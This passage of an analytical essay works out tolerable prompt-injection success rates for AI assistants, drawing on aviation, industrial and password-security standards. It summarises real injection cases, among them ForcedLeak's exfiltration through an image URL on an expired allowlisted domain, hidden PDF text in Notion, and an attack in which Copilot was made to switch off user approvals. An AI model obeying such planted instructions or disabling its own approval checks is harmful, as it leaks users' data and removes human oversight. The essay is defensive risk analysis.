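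The guidance also restricts averaging. If a failure can happen only during landing, its probability has to meet the limit during landings, and the manufacturer cannot average it over hours of cruising. By the same reasoning, if an owner's assistant does work like the one desktop scenario in which Shade succeeded against Opus 5, the owner should use Shade's 7.5% success rate in that scenario, not the 0.54% average.

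### Industrial safety

A chemical plant may have an automatic system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often such a system may fail.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems that rarely have to act | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour, for systems in frequent or constant use |
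|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can choose a level by working backwards from a tolerable risk. Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous once every ten years, and an explosion would kill the worker on duty. If the company accepts a 1 in 20,000 chance of that death each year, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. In a risk estimate for an assistant, the attack success rate replaces the shutdown system's chance of failure, and hostile inputs replace emergencies.

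In its guidance, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regards a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the company has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. By the same reasoning, a company whose LLM assistant already meets its failure limit should still remove a permission the assistant never uses if it can easily do so.

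Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, and that measuring reliability helps to find those chances. He thinks measurement is possible in some cases but unlikely to be practical in all of them.

For software, a SIL is weaker evidence than the table suggests. IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices at each level, but *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) calls it "astonishing" that engineers still do not agree on what following those practices shows about the finished system. An AI vendor's list of good security practices is weak evidence for the same reason.

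### Passwords and PINs

The US government's early rules for online identity checks set a limit on successful attacks. *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (M-04-04), a December 2003 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, defined four levels of assurance. Agencies chose a level for each online service according to the harm that would follow if the wrong person got in. A bulletin from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2011) lists six kinds of harm, including financial loss, the release of sensitive information and danger to personal safety. Agencies rated each kind separately and chose a level high enough for all of them. A service that could expose sensitive records needed at least Level 2, even if nobody could lose money.

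*Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr, Dodson and Polk, 2006) set out NIST's technical requirements for each level. At Level 1, an attacker who knew the user name could have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing the password online over the password's life. At Level 2, the limit was 1 in 16,384. Levels 3 and 4 required a second form of proof, such as a cryptographic key.

A service could meet the cap by limiting guesses. If it assigns PINs at random, the attacker's chance is the number of different guesses divided by the number of possible PINs. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 values, so the service could allow 9 guesses at Level 1 and none at Level 2. With six digits, it could allow 976 guesses at Level 1 and 61 at Level 2. These totals cover the whole life of the PIN. If the service allowed three wrong guesses a day, an attacker could make all 976 in about 11 months.

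NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the current revision, no longer sets a maximum chance of a successful guess. It limits an account to 100 consecutive failed attempts, requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only form of proof, and rules out common passwords. An operator can check these rules directly, whereas the old cap required an estimate of how predictable people's passwords are. But if the real user logs in and resets the count, the attacker can start again, so the new rules don't limit the total number of guesses over the password's life.

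### Why an attack is not like a broken part

A hydraulic pump wears out at a rate that engineers can measure, and when it fails does not depend on how much damage the failure would do. Software does not wear out, and a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, so how often it fails depends on which inputs arrive, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. An attacker chooses those inputs and can keep sending one that works, as Khan did with his issue title on a copy of Cline's project.

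The FAA usually tells manufacturers to assume a probability of 1 for conditions an aircraft is designed to handle, such as flying in cloud. The owner of an assistant that reads mail from strangers can similarly assume that hostile messages will arrive. If the secret is valuable enough to attract a capable attacker, the owner should also consider what happens when one of those messages works.

Copies of an assistant tend to fail together, unlike pumps on different aircraft, where wear on one is little help in predicting when another will fail. Leaks from thousands of employees' mailboxes could therefore count as a single failure under the FAA's definition.

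Updates also make old test results less useful. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. An AI provider can change a product without the customer doing anything, as Microsoft did when it fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot. An update could also introduce a flaw. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

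### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Even without an attacker, nobody can test a flight computer for long enough to show that it meets the strictest limits. Butler and Finelli consider a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so engineers testing one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should still expect to wait about 114 years.

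Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analyse, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how far a clean record should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and runs it for t₀ hours without a failure. If the rate is constant, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

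t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that survives 1,000 hours has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion. Reaching a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing without a failure. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program can be more confident, but almost all of that confidence comes from the earlier reason, not the test. Applied to attempts instead of hours, the formula gives Fiu about a 50% chance of protecting its file from another 6,000 emails of the same kind.

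Assistants have an advantage over flight computers in testing, because a tester can continuously send hostile emails to a copy of the assistant, even if attackers rarely send them. Butler and Finelli note that engineers can test a system quickly if it rarely receives inputs in normal use. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the wait for a failure at the one-in-a-billion rate drops to about 16 days. At Fiu's cost of 8 cents per email, the 30 million failed attacks needed to support a success rate below 1 in 10 million would cost about $2.4 million, which a large developer could afford.

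As in Irarrázaval's contest, the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini made a related point about ordinary software in 2011. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts were shifting to whether the test conditions were realistic and whether the program judging the results was correct.

Combining several defences may help less than their separate failure rates suggest, because they may fail on the same inputs. If three programs vote on every answer, each is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.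 One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. A hostile email that reads like ordinary work may be one of these hard inputs. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier and then misled Copilot.

Engineers disagree about whether to keep numerical failure targets when nobody can show that a system meets them. Littlewood and Strigini report that some respected colleagues reject probabilities for design errors, because demanding them wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Others cite the difficulty of demonstrating such targets to defend DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software that relied on good development practice instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini want to keep the numbers, since a calculation can reveal, before a system enters service,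 that there is little basis for confidence in it. They also deny that 1 in 10,000 or any other figure is a universal limit on what engineers can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Their position makes sense for assistants, because an owner who finds that no feasible test could confirm the required rate learns that the system itself has to change.

### What an assistant's owner can borrow

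An owner can sort secrets by the harm a leak would cause before choosing a model. HSE's stricter limit for the public is a useful precedent. A client whose file sits in a company's mailbox did not choose the assistant and may gain nothing from it, so the client's file deserves a stricter limit than the company's own papers. The owner should also write the limit down before looking at test results, because someone who first learns that a favourite model fails 0.5% of the time may decide that 0.5% is tolerable.

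Caps on attempts are harder to copy, because a login page can detect every wrong guess but an assistant can't count attacks it fails to recognise. The owner can instead cap, for example, the number of messages from unknown senders that the assistant reads each day. With a cap of 20 a day, Fiu would have read only a small fraction of its email, which at first arrived at a rate of 56 an hour. However, an attacker could fill the quota and delay messages from honest strangers. The cap also has to cover the whole company, or an attacker could send one message to each of 5,000 employees. Even then, 100 attempts against an assistant may be more dangerous than 100 guesses at a random PIN, because a failed injection may show the attacker how to write a better one, while a wrong guess only rules out one number.

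Independent layers of protection can loosen the failure limit that the model itself has to meet. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never let engineers assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower rate had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. For an email assistant, a separate mechanism could be a mail server that refuses to send anything from the assistant's account, whatever the model has read. A second model that checks the same emails is a weaker layer. If each model misses 1% of attacks, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 100 does when the same attacks fool both.

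## Calculating a tolerable attack success rate

The owner of an assistant can start with the loss they would accept in a year and work down to the highest tolerable success rate per attempt. Aircraft regulators use the same approach, deriving a limit for each failure from a limit for the whole aircraft. The inputs are rough, but the calculation can show whether a measured rate is ten times too high or ten thousand times too high.

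*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes two ways for AI developers to state a risk tolerance. The preferred way is as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than an X% chance of Y amount of damage per year. If severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a harmful scenario and cap its probability. Both approaches work for an assistant that holds secrets.

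### Losses the owner can absorb

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the damage from cyberattacks that use AI. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step of an attack works, and the damage from each success. For an assistant, the first two factors give n, the number of attempts per year. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is the loss given success and T is the expected yearly loss the owner will tolerate, then

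n × p × L ≤ T

and dividing by n × L gives the tolerable rate:

p_max = T / (n × L)

This formula holds even if the attempts are not independent, because the expected total loss is always the sum of the expected losses from each attempt. T should be only the share of the yearly limit that the owner assigns to prompt injection.

L has to be the mean loss, which can be much higher than the typical one. Suppose nine out of ten leaks cost a firm $20,000 and the tenth costs $2.32 million because it leads to a lawsuit. The mean is $250,000. If the firm used the typical $20,000, its tolerable rate would be 12.5 times too high.

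### Losses that must almost never happen

A hundred leaks a year at $50 each have the same expected annual cost, $5,000, as a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a $5 million loss. A firm with $1 million in assets can pay for the small leaks out of its income, but the large loss would put it out of business, leaving no later years over which to average it out. The firm might also enter L as $1 million because it can't lose more than it has. That would leave out the $4 million its customers would bear and make the calculated rate five times too high.

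Expected loss is useless when the harm can't sensibly be given a monetary value. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, notes that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. An infinite L makes p_max zero, which would rule out every deployment. A leaked secret is far less serious, but it can pose a similar problem. If a dissident's address book leaked, no amount of money would make up for the arrests that might follow.

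In such cases the owner can choose e, the highest acceptable probability of at least one success in a year. If the attempts are independent, p has to satisfy

1 - (1 - p)^n ≤ e

and when e is small, the solution is very close to

p_max ≈ e / n

If the attempts are not independent, e/n is still safe, because the chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes between attempts that each have a randomly chosen goal and repeated attempts at one goal. At the same average success rate, repeated attempts at one goal are less likely to succeed at least once than attempts at random goals, so e/n is stricter than necessary for them.

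The expected-loss formula suits an owner who could pay L two or three times in a bad year and stay in business. If a single successful attack would close the business, or the leaked secret could put someone in danger, the probability formula is more suitable. A medical practice might calculate both rates and use the lower one.

### Three deployments

All the inputs in this table are illustrative. The last row uses the 8 cents that each email cost Irarrázaval.

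| | Personal key with a spending cap | Small firm's client records | Production or payment key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | T = $50 | T = $5,000 | e = 1 in 1,000 |
| Attempts per year (n) | 50 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Loss given success (L) | $200 | $250,000 | Not priced |
| Tolerable rate | 0.5% (1 in 200) | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) |
| Independent attempts without a failure needed to show it at 95% | About 600 | About 150,000 | About 30 million |
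| Cost of the test | $48 | $12,000 | $2.4 million |

The $200 loss for the personal key could be $150 in charges, the most its spending cap allows, plus an evening spent replacing the key. At the tolerable rate, the owner would lose a key about once every four years. The upper bound from Fiu's contest was 0.05%, a tenth of the tolerable rate, so a similar assistant passes if it faces similar attacks. Opus 5 in a browser with auto mode off does not pass if the 3.70% that Anthropic measured without safeguards applies, because the expected loss would be $370 a year.

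The small firm could tolerate one successful attack every 50 years on average. Fiu's upper bound is 25 times too high, so a similar assistant may or may not be safe enough. The 0.2% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark is 100 times too high. At that rate, the firm should expect to lose $500,000 a year.

The firm also has to decide whether it could survive a $250,000 loss. If not, it should use the probability formula. With e at 1 in 1,000, the tolerable rate drops from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in a million. The test would then need about 3 million attempts and cost about $240,000, nearly as much as the loss.

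A system is likely to pass such a test only if its true attack success rate is well below the tolerable rate. If the true rate is half the tolerable rate, the system has only a 22% chance of getting through the test without a successful attack. The tester can plan from the start to allow one successful attack, but then needs more attempts. With one success in N attempts, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/N instead of 3/N, so the small firm would need about 237,000 attempts instead of 150,000.

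### How sensitive the rate is to the inputs

The table shows how the small firm's tolerable rate changes if n and L are ten times lower or higher and T stays at $5,000.

| | L = $25,000 | L = $250,000 | L = $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 100 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| n = 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| n = 10,000 | 0.002% | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |

The most lenient rate is 10,000 times the strictest, and the number of test attempts ranges from 1,500 to 15 million. A firm that doesn't know which cell applies to it should be cautious about a precise-looking answer. Ten times as many attempts would lower the tolerable rate to 0.05% for the personal key, which leaves no margin above Fiu's upper bound, and to 1 in 100 million for the production key. L doesn't appear in the probability formula, but a larger loss is a reason to choose a smaller e.

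More valuable secrets attract more attempts, so n and L tend to rise together, and multiplying their separate averages can understate the risk. Suppose the firm is equally likely to have a quiet year, with 200 attempts and a loss of $50,000 per success, or a year in which criminals target it, with 1,800 attempts and a loss of $450,000 per success. The averages are still 1,000 attempts and $250,000, which multiply to $250 million, but the average of n × L is $410 million. The tolerable rate therefore falls from 0.002% to about 0.0012%.

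Murray and colleagues handle uncertainty by asking experts for a most likely value and a range for each input. They then draw thousands of random combinations to estimate the spread of possible losses. The result can be a statement such as "a 5% chance of losing more than $1 million this year", which is more informative than an average. A small firm can get much of the benefit by repeating the calculation with pessimistic inputs. If the measured rate is still acceptable, better estimates would not change the decision.

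### Whose tolerance counts

If a user of an assistant faces ten attacks a year and each has a 0.2% chance of success, the user has about a 2% chance of suffering a successful attack that year. If a success costs $200, the expected annual loss is $4, which many people would accept for a useful assistant. But if a million people use the same product, about 20,000 attacks succeed each year, at a total cost of $4 million. A provider that wanted no more than 20 successes a year would need a success rate per attack of 0.0002%, a thousand times lower.

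If users understand the risk, can switch the assistant off and bear the whole loss themselves, their tolerance should count for a lot. The 20,000 successful attacks then result from a million reasonable choices. The provider still has reason to set a stricter limit, because stolen money can pay for better attacks and one flaw may expose all users at once.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show why shared flaws are a problem for an insurer. If failures are independent, the average loss per customer becomes more predictable as the number of customers grows. If all customers can fail together with probability q, for example after a bad model update, the variance of the average loss never falls below

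q × (1 - q) × D²

where D is the difference between a customer's expected loss with the shared failure and without it. With a million customers and independent failures, the 20,000 successes would vary by only a few hundred from year to year. If a shared flaw instead exposed everyone in 2% of years, the long-run average would be the same, but most years would have no victims and the bad ones would have a million. An individual user has a 2% chance of loss in both cases and can't tell them apart.

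Some of the loss may fall on people who never accepted the risk. When the small firm's assistant leaks client records, the $250,000 loss counts only the firm's own costs, such as legal fees and lost business. If the leak also costs each of 500 clients $2,000 that nobody reimburses, the total loss is $1.25 million and the tolerable rate falls to 0.0004%.

Even if L includes the clients' losses, the firm still chooses T, so it seems fairer to also limit each client's risk, as HSE does for members of the public. If a successful attack exposes every file and no client should face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure per year, then with 1,000 attempts a year the tolerable success rate is 1 in a million, 20 times stricter than the rate based on the firm's own losses. The firm could justify a looser limit if clients knew about the assistant and chose it for a lower fee.

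### The cost of refusing

An owner who refuses every deployment above p_max also loses the benefits of those deployments. Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable if its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk combined. Suppose the small firm's assistant would save $30,000 of staff time a year and its safeguards cost $10,000. Without insurance, the firm breaks even when expected losses reach $20,000. That happens at a success rate of 0.008%, four times the rate implied by its $5,000 limit.

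At a success rate of 0.004%, the firm would lose $10,000 a year on average and still be $10,000 better off with the assistant. A $5,000 limit on the average annual loss would lead the firm to reject the assistant anyway. That limit may be too strict if the firm can easily pay for a leak, but it is reasonable if a leak would close the firm or if clients bear much of the harm.

The comparison should also include the risk of doing the work without an assistant. If an employee reading the same mail would be tricked into leaking the records once every 40 years, replacing the employee with an assistant that leaks them once every 50 years slightly lowers the risk. If the employee keeps reading the mail too, the two risks add up. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers use different baselines when they judge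 how much risk a new model adds.

The owner can also deploy the assistant with human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes a method that searches for the policy that meets a reliability target with the least human review, then checks that policy on cases not used in the search. Its tests of 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records show that systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on their own, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

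The method can also include a limit on rare, severe losses, but 750 cases are too few to check a strict one. Even with no failures, the upper bound would have been 0.4%, 200 times the small firm's tolerable rate. The audits were also ordinary work, so they can't be used to estimate how often the agents would have obeyed an attacker.

### Failure budgets

Some organisations may prefer to set a fixed allowance of failures rather than do a separate calculation for every secret. Bajaj (2026) proposes such a failure budget in *Evaluation Blindness*. It limits weighted failures per 1,000 requests, counting a critical failure as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5.

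| Class | Examples | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests | Critical failures this allows in 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 | 33 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 | 166 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries, internal search | 20 | 666 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 | 3,333 |

Bajaj recommends choosing the class before the model, with legal, compliance, product and engineering staff involved. This is sensible, and so is setting different limits for two uses of the same model. But the limits are far too loose for leaked secrets. The strictest class allows 33 critical failures, which would cost $8.25 million if each were a $250,000 leak. An assistant that summarises confidential documents might fall under internal productivity, which allows 20 times as many.

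One reason is that the budget counts failures per request, even though most requests are harmless. If 100 of the 100,000 requests contain an attack, the strictest class still allows 33 critical leaks, so a third of the attacks could succeed. The weights also understate how much losses differ. A critical failure counts only six times as much as a low-severity one, but the small firm's loss is 1,250 times the loss from the personal key.

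Bajaj's example contains an error. A credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month, with one critical and one high-severity failure. The weighted total is 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget. The paper instead reports 50% and a status of "warning", although its definitions classify 5% as "healthy" and 50% as "elevated". The same table correctly reports 0.16% for a chatbot, so the mistake seems limited to the credit assistant.

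The evidence for the 0.1% limit is also thin. Bajaj writes that it is consistent with the Basel rules on risk from financial models, but cites an EU regulation on digital resilience for this claim. A budget also counts only the failures someone notices. Monitoring missed 19 of the 36 public incidents Bajaj collected, and these were found only through audits, manual reviews or complaints.

A budget in dollars would avoid the arbitrary weights, because the owner could add up the actual losses and compare them with T. This check would be useful for the personal key, since a second leak within a year would suggest that the estimates were wrong. The small firm would discover such an error too late, because one leak would use up 50 years of its budget.

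### Pricing rare, large losses

Insurers and banks have methods that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Xu and colleagues set an insurance premium as

premium = (1 + a) × expected loss + b × CVaR

where a and b are extra charges that the insurer chooses, and CVaR covers the worst 5%. If the small firm has a 2% yearly chance of losing $250,000, its expected loss is $5,000. The worst 5% of years include all the years with a leak and some without, so the CVaR is $100,000. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.1, the premium would be $16,000, more than three times the expected loss.

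The average loss in the worst 5% of years (the CVaR) is too broad a measure for very rare leaks. A 2% chance of losing $250,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million both have an expected loss of $5,000 and a CVaR of $100,000, so the premium would be the same, although a $5 million loss is far more likely to close the firm. The CVaRs match because, for any fixed loss that occurs less than 5% of the time, this CVaR is 20 times the expected loss. Averaging over only the worst 0.1% of years separates the two cases, giving $250,000 and $5 million. But an insurer would need to know what happens in one year out of a thousand, and AI agents haven't existed long enough to provide that data.

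Xu and colleagues estimate losses from traces, which are records of the actions an agent takes. In a simulated insurance portfolio, using the traces and customer details reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. In 1,000 real traces of coding agents, stepping in before risky actions reduced conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, by 72%. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels without changes, but the labels came from written rules because no history of real insurance claims exists for such agents.

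The method is unsuitable for stolen secrets because one of these rules assigns no loss to an action that only reads, on the grounds that reading changes nothing. But Ayush Paul extracted personal details from Claude just by having it follow links, and a coding agent that reads a password file may send the contents to its model provider. An insurer using this rule would charge nothing for some of the leaks that matter most here.

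An insurance payment may let the firm survive a leak that would otherwise ruin it, but its clients' records remain exposed. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish pricing a loss from preventing it.

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply the idea while the agent is working. They give each task a single risk budget that all its steps share. Before each step, their system samples possible outputs, estimates the harm from the worst ones and checks whether the remaining budget covers it. A risky action early on leaves less of the budget for later steps, so the system can catch a series of actions that each seem acceptable alone.

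With this defence, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 45.5% to 13.95% for Llama3-70B and from 23.75% to 17.05% for Qwen2-72B. Attacks that came directly from the user still succeeded 43.5% and 48.35% of the time, respectively. These are older models, and a newer one might do better, but all four rates with the defence are far above even the 0.5% limit for the personal key. Sampling will also probably miss very rare failures, such as one with a 1 in 50,000 chance, unless the system generates tens of thousands of outputs for each step.

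*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging each action for the risk it adds compared with a safe default, such as doing nothing. It warns that a plan can meet a CVaR limit at the start and then reach a point where the same limit would forbid the next planned step. Risk measures calculated backwards from the last step avoid this problem.

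Some risk scores can't be used to calculate a tolerable rate. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) multiply factors such as the frequency and severity of a threat, then divide by the effectiveness of the controls. A warehouse robot in their example scores 2,563,283. They explain that the scores are only for comparison and are not in units of money or physical harm. An owner could use them to decide which of two designs is riskier, but not whether either is safe enough.

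### What AI developers say they will tolerate

Most large AI developers publish safety frameworks, but a customer is unlikely to find a tolerable attack success rate in them, because they deal with catastrophes such as biological weapons and rarely state an acceptable probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that safety-critical industries judge risk by severity and likelihood, while AI developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do. A model that crosses a threshold requires stronger safeguards, but the threshold does not specify what probability of harm is acceptable once they are in place.

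*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 developers and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as severity times probability. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a lower threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No developer set a measurable requirement for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

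The reviewers work at SaferAI, which helped to write one of the 12 frameworks, and scoring frameworks involves judgement. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI 50% for stating its tolerance as severity times probability, and the other four companies 0%. xAI published a new framework in August 2025, so the two assessments may have scored different documents.

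A developer can set a numerical limit without deciding how much risk it will tolerate. The November edition of the institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To judge whether 1 in 20 is low enough, we would need to know how many people with harmful intentions will ask and how much damage an answer could do.

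Developers have since revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the revised frameworks were more complete but sometimes still lacked quantitative thresholds, and urged Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes common thresholds for cyber and biological misuse, based on expected harm. Its method accounts for how a developer releases a model, so it is closer to the calculation for an assistant than a threshold based on capability alone.

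Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company says it evaluates whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". A customer can't use "sufficient" as a value for T or e. Even a precise figure from OpenAI would not establish what failure rate a small firm can tolerate, because OpenAI doesn't know what the firm's client records contain or whether the firm could survive losing them.

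## Limiting what one successful attack can do

If the limit for a payment key is one successful attack in 10 million attempts, a company would have to see about 30 million attacks in a row fail to show that the key is safe enough. It could instead redesign the system so that a successful attack does less damage.

Suppose the company puts a broker, a conventional program that holds the key, between the assistant and the bank. The assistant sends it a request to pay a particular invoice. The broker checks the request against fixed rules, adds the key, sends the payment to the bank and returns only a confirmation. Because the key never enters the model's context, no email can make the model reveal it. An attacker can still trick the model into requesting a payment, but the broker pays out no more than $10,000 a day, so the company can lose at most that much to one successful attack if it notices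 the theft within a day.

If the company tolerates an expected loss of $5,000 a year and expects 10,000 attempts, the tolerable rate is

$5,000 / (10,000 × $10,000) = 0.005%

or 1 in 20,000. About 60,000 attempts without a failure would support that rate, and at Fiu's 8 cents per email they would cost $4,800 instead of $2.4 million.

The model is as easy to trick as before. At the tolerable rate, the company should expect a successful attack every two years. It can accept this because it would survive losing $10,000, whereas the theft of an unrestricted key could ruin it.

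The company can also calculate the cap from a success rate it has measured, using T / (n × p). The cap would be $1,000 at 0.05%, the upper bound from Fiu's contest, and $89 at the 0.56% that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 in coding, which is too low to pay most invoices.

### What the cap assumes

An attacker whose email works once will probably send it again. If the company takes ten days to notice, the attacker can collect $10,000 a day. The loss given success is then $100,000, and the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 200,000. The company therefore needs to compare payments with invoices every day, and the daily limit has to apply to all copies of the assistant combined.

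Limits such as spending caps also have to be stored where no agent can edit them. Willison describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which a hostile instruction made GitHub Copilot edit its own settings and switch off user approvals. Developers have since stopped some agents from changing their own settings, but Rehberger showed that two coding agents on the same computer could change each other's.

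Some payments commit the company to more than the amount paid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and renews it. The rules may allow both the supplier and the amount, but the agent has signed a contract that nobody authorised. The broker would need a separate rule that sends new commitments to a person.

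### Narrow and short-lived credentials

OpenAI advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared keys. A trusted service should keep those keys and issue temporary credentials for one task and one resource, which the agent should use without loading them into its context window. A token that can only read one folder also gives a thief fewer routes to other credentials, which lowers the later terms in the loss formula for coding agents.

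Expiry helps if a thief copies a credential and uses it later, but not if an attacker tricks the agent into misusing it during the task, while it is still valid. OpenAI also notes that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. A token the agent has already passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops.

The same approach can limit how many records an attack exposes. The small firm with 500 clients expected to lose $250,000 if all their files leaked. If the assistant could open only the five files it needs for its current task, and the loss were proportional to the number of files, the loss would fall to $2,500 and the tolerable rate would rise from 0.002% to 0.2%. But some costs don't depend on how many files leak. If $50,000 of the original $250,000 were legal and investigation fees that any leak would trigger, the loss would fall only to $52,000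 and the tolerable rate would be about 0.01%.

The restriction also protects clients, because a successful attack now exposes 1% of them instead of all of them. If every file is equally likely to be exposed, the firm can keep each client's yearly risk below 1 in 1,000 with an attack success rate of 1 in 10,000. Without the restriction, the rate would have to be 1 in a million.

### Removing the outbound channel

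A cap on payments doesn't protect secrets whose disclosure is itself the harm. For these, Willison recommends removing the assistant's ability to send data out, which he considers generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove.

The owner has to find every route by which data can leave the system. In 2025, the company Noma Security discovered ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce assistant. An outsider typed instructions into a sales enquiry form, and when an employee asked about the enquiry, the assistant put customers' email addresses into the web address of an image. Salesforce only allowed images from listed domains, but one listed domain had expired, so the researchers bought it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the assistant from producing links to untrusted sites. In the note-taking product Notion, hidden text in a PDF could make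 the agent pass client data to its search tool, which accepted full web addresses as well as search terms.

If the list of permitted destinations is correct, a tricked model cannot send the secret to the attacker. The remaining risk is a mistake in the list, which testing the model with a million hostile emails may not reveal. The company therefore has to review the list directly, especially after an update gives the assistant a new tool.

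Willison objects to treating security as a matter of tolerances, and considers even 99% a failing grade. He otherwise agreed with most of a 2025 article in *The Economist*, which suggested that AI engineers should learn from Victorian bridge builders, who overbuilt to allow for unreliable iron. His objection is strong against stacking filters that each miss some attacks, but weaker against the broker, which enforces its limit every time. With the broker, the company tolerates some uncertainty only about how often it will lose up to $10,000.

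### Asking the user, and setting decoys

An assistant can also ask a person for approval before it does something irreversible. If the person misses a share m of the harmful requests, the model's tolerable failure rate is the original rate divided by m. For the payment key, a person who misses one in ten would raise the tolerable rate from 0.005% to 0.05%, while one who approves almost everything out of habit and misses eight in ten would raise it only to about 0.006%.

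Asking for approval less often should help people stay attentive. For example, the company could require approval only for new recipients and payments above $2,000. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is not enough to judge a request. Approval before sending does not stop the agent from reading a secret, which it might then disclose by another route.

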